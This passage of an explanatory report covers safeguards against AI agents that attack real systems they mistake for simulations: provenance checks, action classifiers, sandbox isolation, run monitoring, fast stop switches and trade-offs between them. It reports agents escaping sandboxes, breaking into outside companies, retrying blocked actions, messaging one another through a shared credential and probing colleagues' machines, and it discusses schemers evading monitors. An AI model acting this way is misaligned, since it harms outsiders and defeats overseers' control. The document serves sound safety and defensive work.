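A separate check can stop a harmful action even if the agent remains convinced that it is right. She and colleagues built one, called ProvenanceGuard, for agents that misunderstand their users. Before the agent uses a tool, the guard asks three questions:

1. Does the tool's documentation show that it fits some part of the user's request?
2. Does every detail, such as a recipient or an amount, come from the request or from earlier results?
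3. Does the evidence support only this reading of the request?

ProvenanceGuard can block an action or ask the user if any of its checks fails. Researchers compared it with a language model that simply judged whether each action was aligned, using 11 models to run the checks. On one benchmark, ProvenanceGuard reduced the average error rate on misaligned runs from 44.3% to 2.1%. On another, it reduced that rate from 32.4% to 18.7% and interrupted fewer of the runs in which the agent was completing its task successfully (13.0%, down from 31.2%).

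The guard relies on the request, the documentation and the results of earlier actions rather than on the agent's own explanation, which makes it harder for a convenient excuse to influence the verdict. But it cannot correct a false belief that comes from that evidence, as when the prompt contains a false statement that there is no internet access.

Anthropic tested a more general check, the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, on its three main incidents. The classifier reviews each proposed action that the user has not already allowed and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It was not running during the incidents, but Anthropic estimated how many actions it would have blocked and restarted the models after some of the blocks.

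| Incident | Actions denied | What the model usually did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried a similar action and met another block |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information |

The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block the intended activities of such exercises, which may explain the low figure. In Leveson's terms, the classifier was a second controller with much the same wrong model of the situation as the agent. A check of this kind needs its own source of facts, such as a list of permitted targets. Anthropic now asks evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

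Even a low denial rate can disrupt a long attack. If an attack needs ten actions and the check denies each one independently 7% of the time, the agent completes all ten without a denial about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). With a 66% denial rate, it does so about once in 48,000 attempts. Real denials are not independent, though, because a classifier that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise will probably make the same mistake at every step. An agent can also try again after a denial. Claude Code prompts the user for approval after three denials in a row, which makes it harder for an agent to keep trying unnoticed.

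OpenAI has a similar safeguard called auto-review. A second model examines actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on recorded runs from the July attack, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

Asking a person for approval helps only if they know something the agent doesn't or notice something it missed. For example, a person who knows that a folder doesn't exist can stop an agent from moving files into it. But a user who approves dozens of commands an hour may not read each one. This may be why, among the flagged Claude Code sessions, serious harm was more common when users approved actions by hand. The rule that the agent must ask is also safer when the harness enforces it than when it is only stated in the conversation, where the agent can lose track of it.

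A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may be misled if the agent sincerely but wrongly writes that its target is a simulation. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason. The monitor flagged far more of the run when it judged the actions without the reasoning. But removing the reasoning is not always better, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. The safest approach is to judge the actions both with and without the agent's reasoning.

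### Limiting what an action can reach

Isolation protects outsiders whatever the agent believes, as long as the isolation holds. A model that mistakes the internet for a simulation cannot hurt anyone if it has no internet connection. Anthropic had been relying largely on the configuration of each test environment for isolation, and one misconfiguration was enough to break it. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

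OpenAI's isolation failed for a different reason, because its agents found unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environment it built in response. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, a sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack these defences so that it can repair them. These models have escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, which suggests that no single layer would hold against a capable agent trying to get out.

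Limited permissions reduce the damage an agent can do inside the boundary. Before July, many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credential for the package store, which made it easy for them to leave messages for one another. OpenAI later removed the shared credential from new work. Similarly, an office agent that can read a database but not change it cannot wipe it, even if the agent is wrong about what the database contains.

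Backups can restore lost data, but they cannot undo a leak or a break-in. They have to be stored where the agent cannot delete them. A user should try restoring from a backup rather than rely on the agent's account of whether it will work. The Replit agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he used one to recover his company's database.

Full isolation also cannot last if people want to use the model for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and makes each move to the next stage depend on a safety review. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal use, employees run the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages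 and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring, and a false belief can weaken all three.

### Stopping a run in time

OpenAI now monitors all use of its frontier models in research and by its own staff. In August, it estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Those agents wrote openly about cheating, which made them unusually easy to catch. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

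An alert helps only if someone acts on it. In its August report, OpenAI said staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On September 20, an agent working on a training task got through a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers to block such connections.

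OpenAI has since made the final step much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the system fails, the models stop producing output.

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its worst run. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the model averaged one action every 19 to 65 seconds. At that pace, an agent would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, but about 140 to 470 in two and a half hours. Most of the delay in September came before the decision to stop, and a faster switch does not shorten that part. Like the agent, the person deciding has to work out what is happening from incomplete evidence.

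Monitoring single actions can also miss a gradual drift away from the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and later restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows the whole run. When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, searched other machines under its user's account for no good reason, and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. Anthropic's research model began its attack in much the same way, but the OpenAI model's attempts failed, so the harm remained small even though the monitor missed them.

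OpenAI also wants developers to justify a training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured documentation that would ideally become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such an argument should cover agents that attack because of mistaken beliefs as well as agents that would gain from attacking.

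### Where safeguards conflict

Telling agents the truth about their situation reduces honest mistakes, but it may also help a schemer, which needs to know when it is being tested and what its overseers can see. This risk is smaller when developers disclose what agents may do than when they disclose how agents are monitored. A schemer would learn little from a list of permitted systems, since it probably knows already that people do not want it to attack strangers. But if it is told that nobody reads its transcript, it learns when it can misbehave safely. Developers can therefore tell agents what they may do and how to stop, while saying less about how misconduct is detected. With this approach, the July agents would still have had to guess about the judge, but they would have had a better alternative to attacking.

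Some safeguards depend on agents having false beliefs. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that expose any agent that touches them, and tests of misconduct often use invented people and companies. Agents that encounter these inventions more often have more reason to suspect that the next company or warning is also invented. A developer could reserve a channel for statements about scope and safety and never lie in it, even during a test.

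Training against a monitor's alerts creates another conflict, because a model punished whenever its reasoning reveals bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but leave them out of its reasoning. Anthropic therefore tries to avoid training on reasoning text, but in spring 2026 it discovered that some of its runs had done so by accident. When it added its new sandbox-escape classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier so that models would not have an incentive to evade it.

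Safeguards also interfere with tests of a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's classifiers against cyberattacks would have stopped all three of its main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had attacked anyone. But they would have been responding to the hacking task itself, so they would stop harmless exercises too. To measure what a model can do, evaluators have to switch off such protections and then depend more on isolation.

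Isolating an agent during training may make it more likely to mistake a real system for a simulation later and cause harm there. Offline training gives a model more of the experience that Anthropic suspects teaches it to assume it is in a simulation. Developers could counter this by training models to treat a system as real unless there is good evidence that it isn't, and by penalising reckless behaviour in simulations just as they would on a live network.
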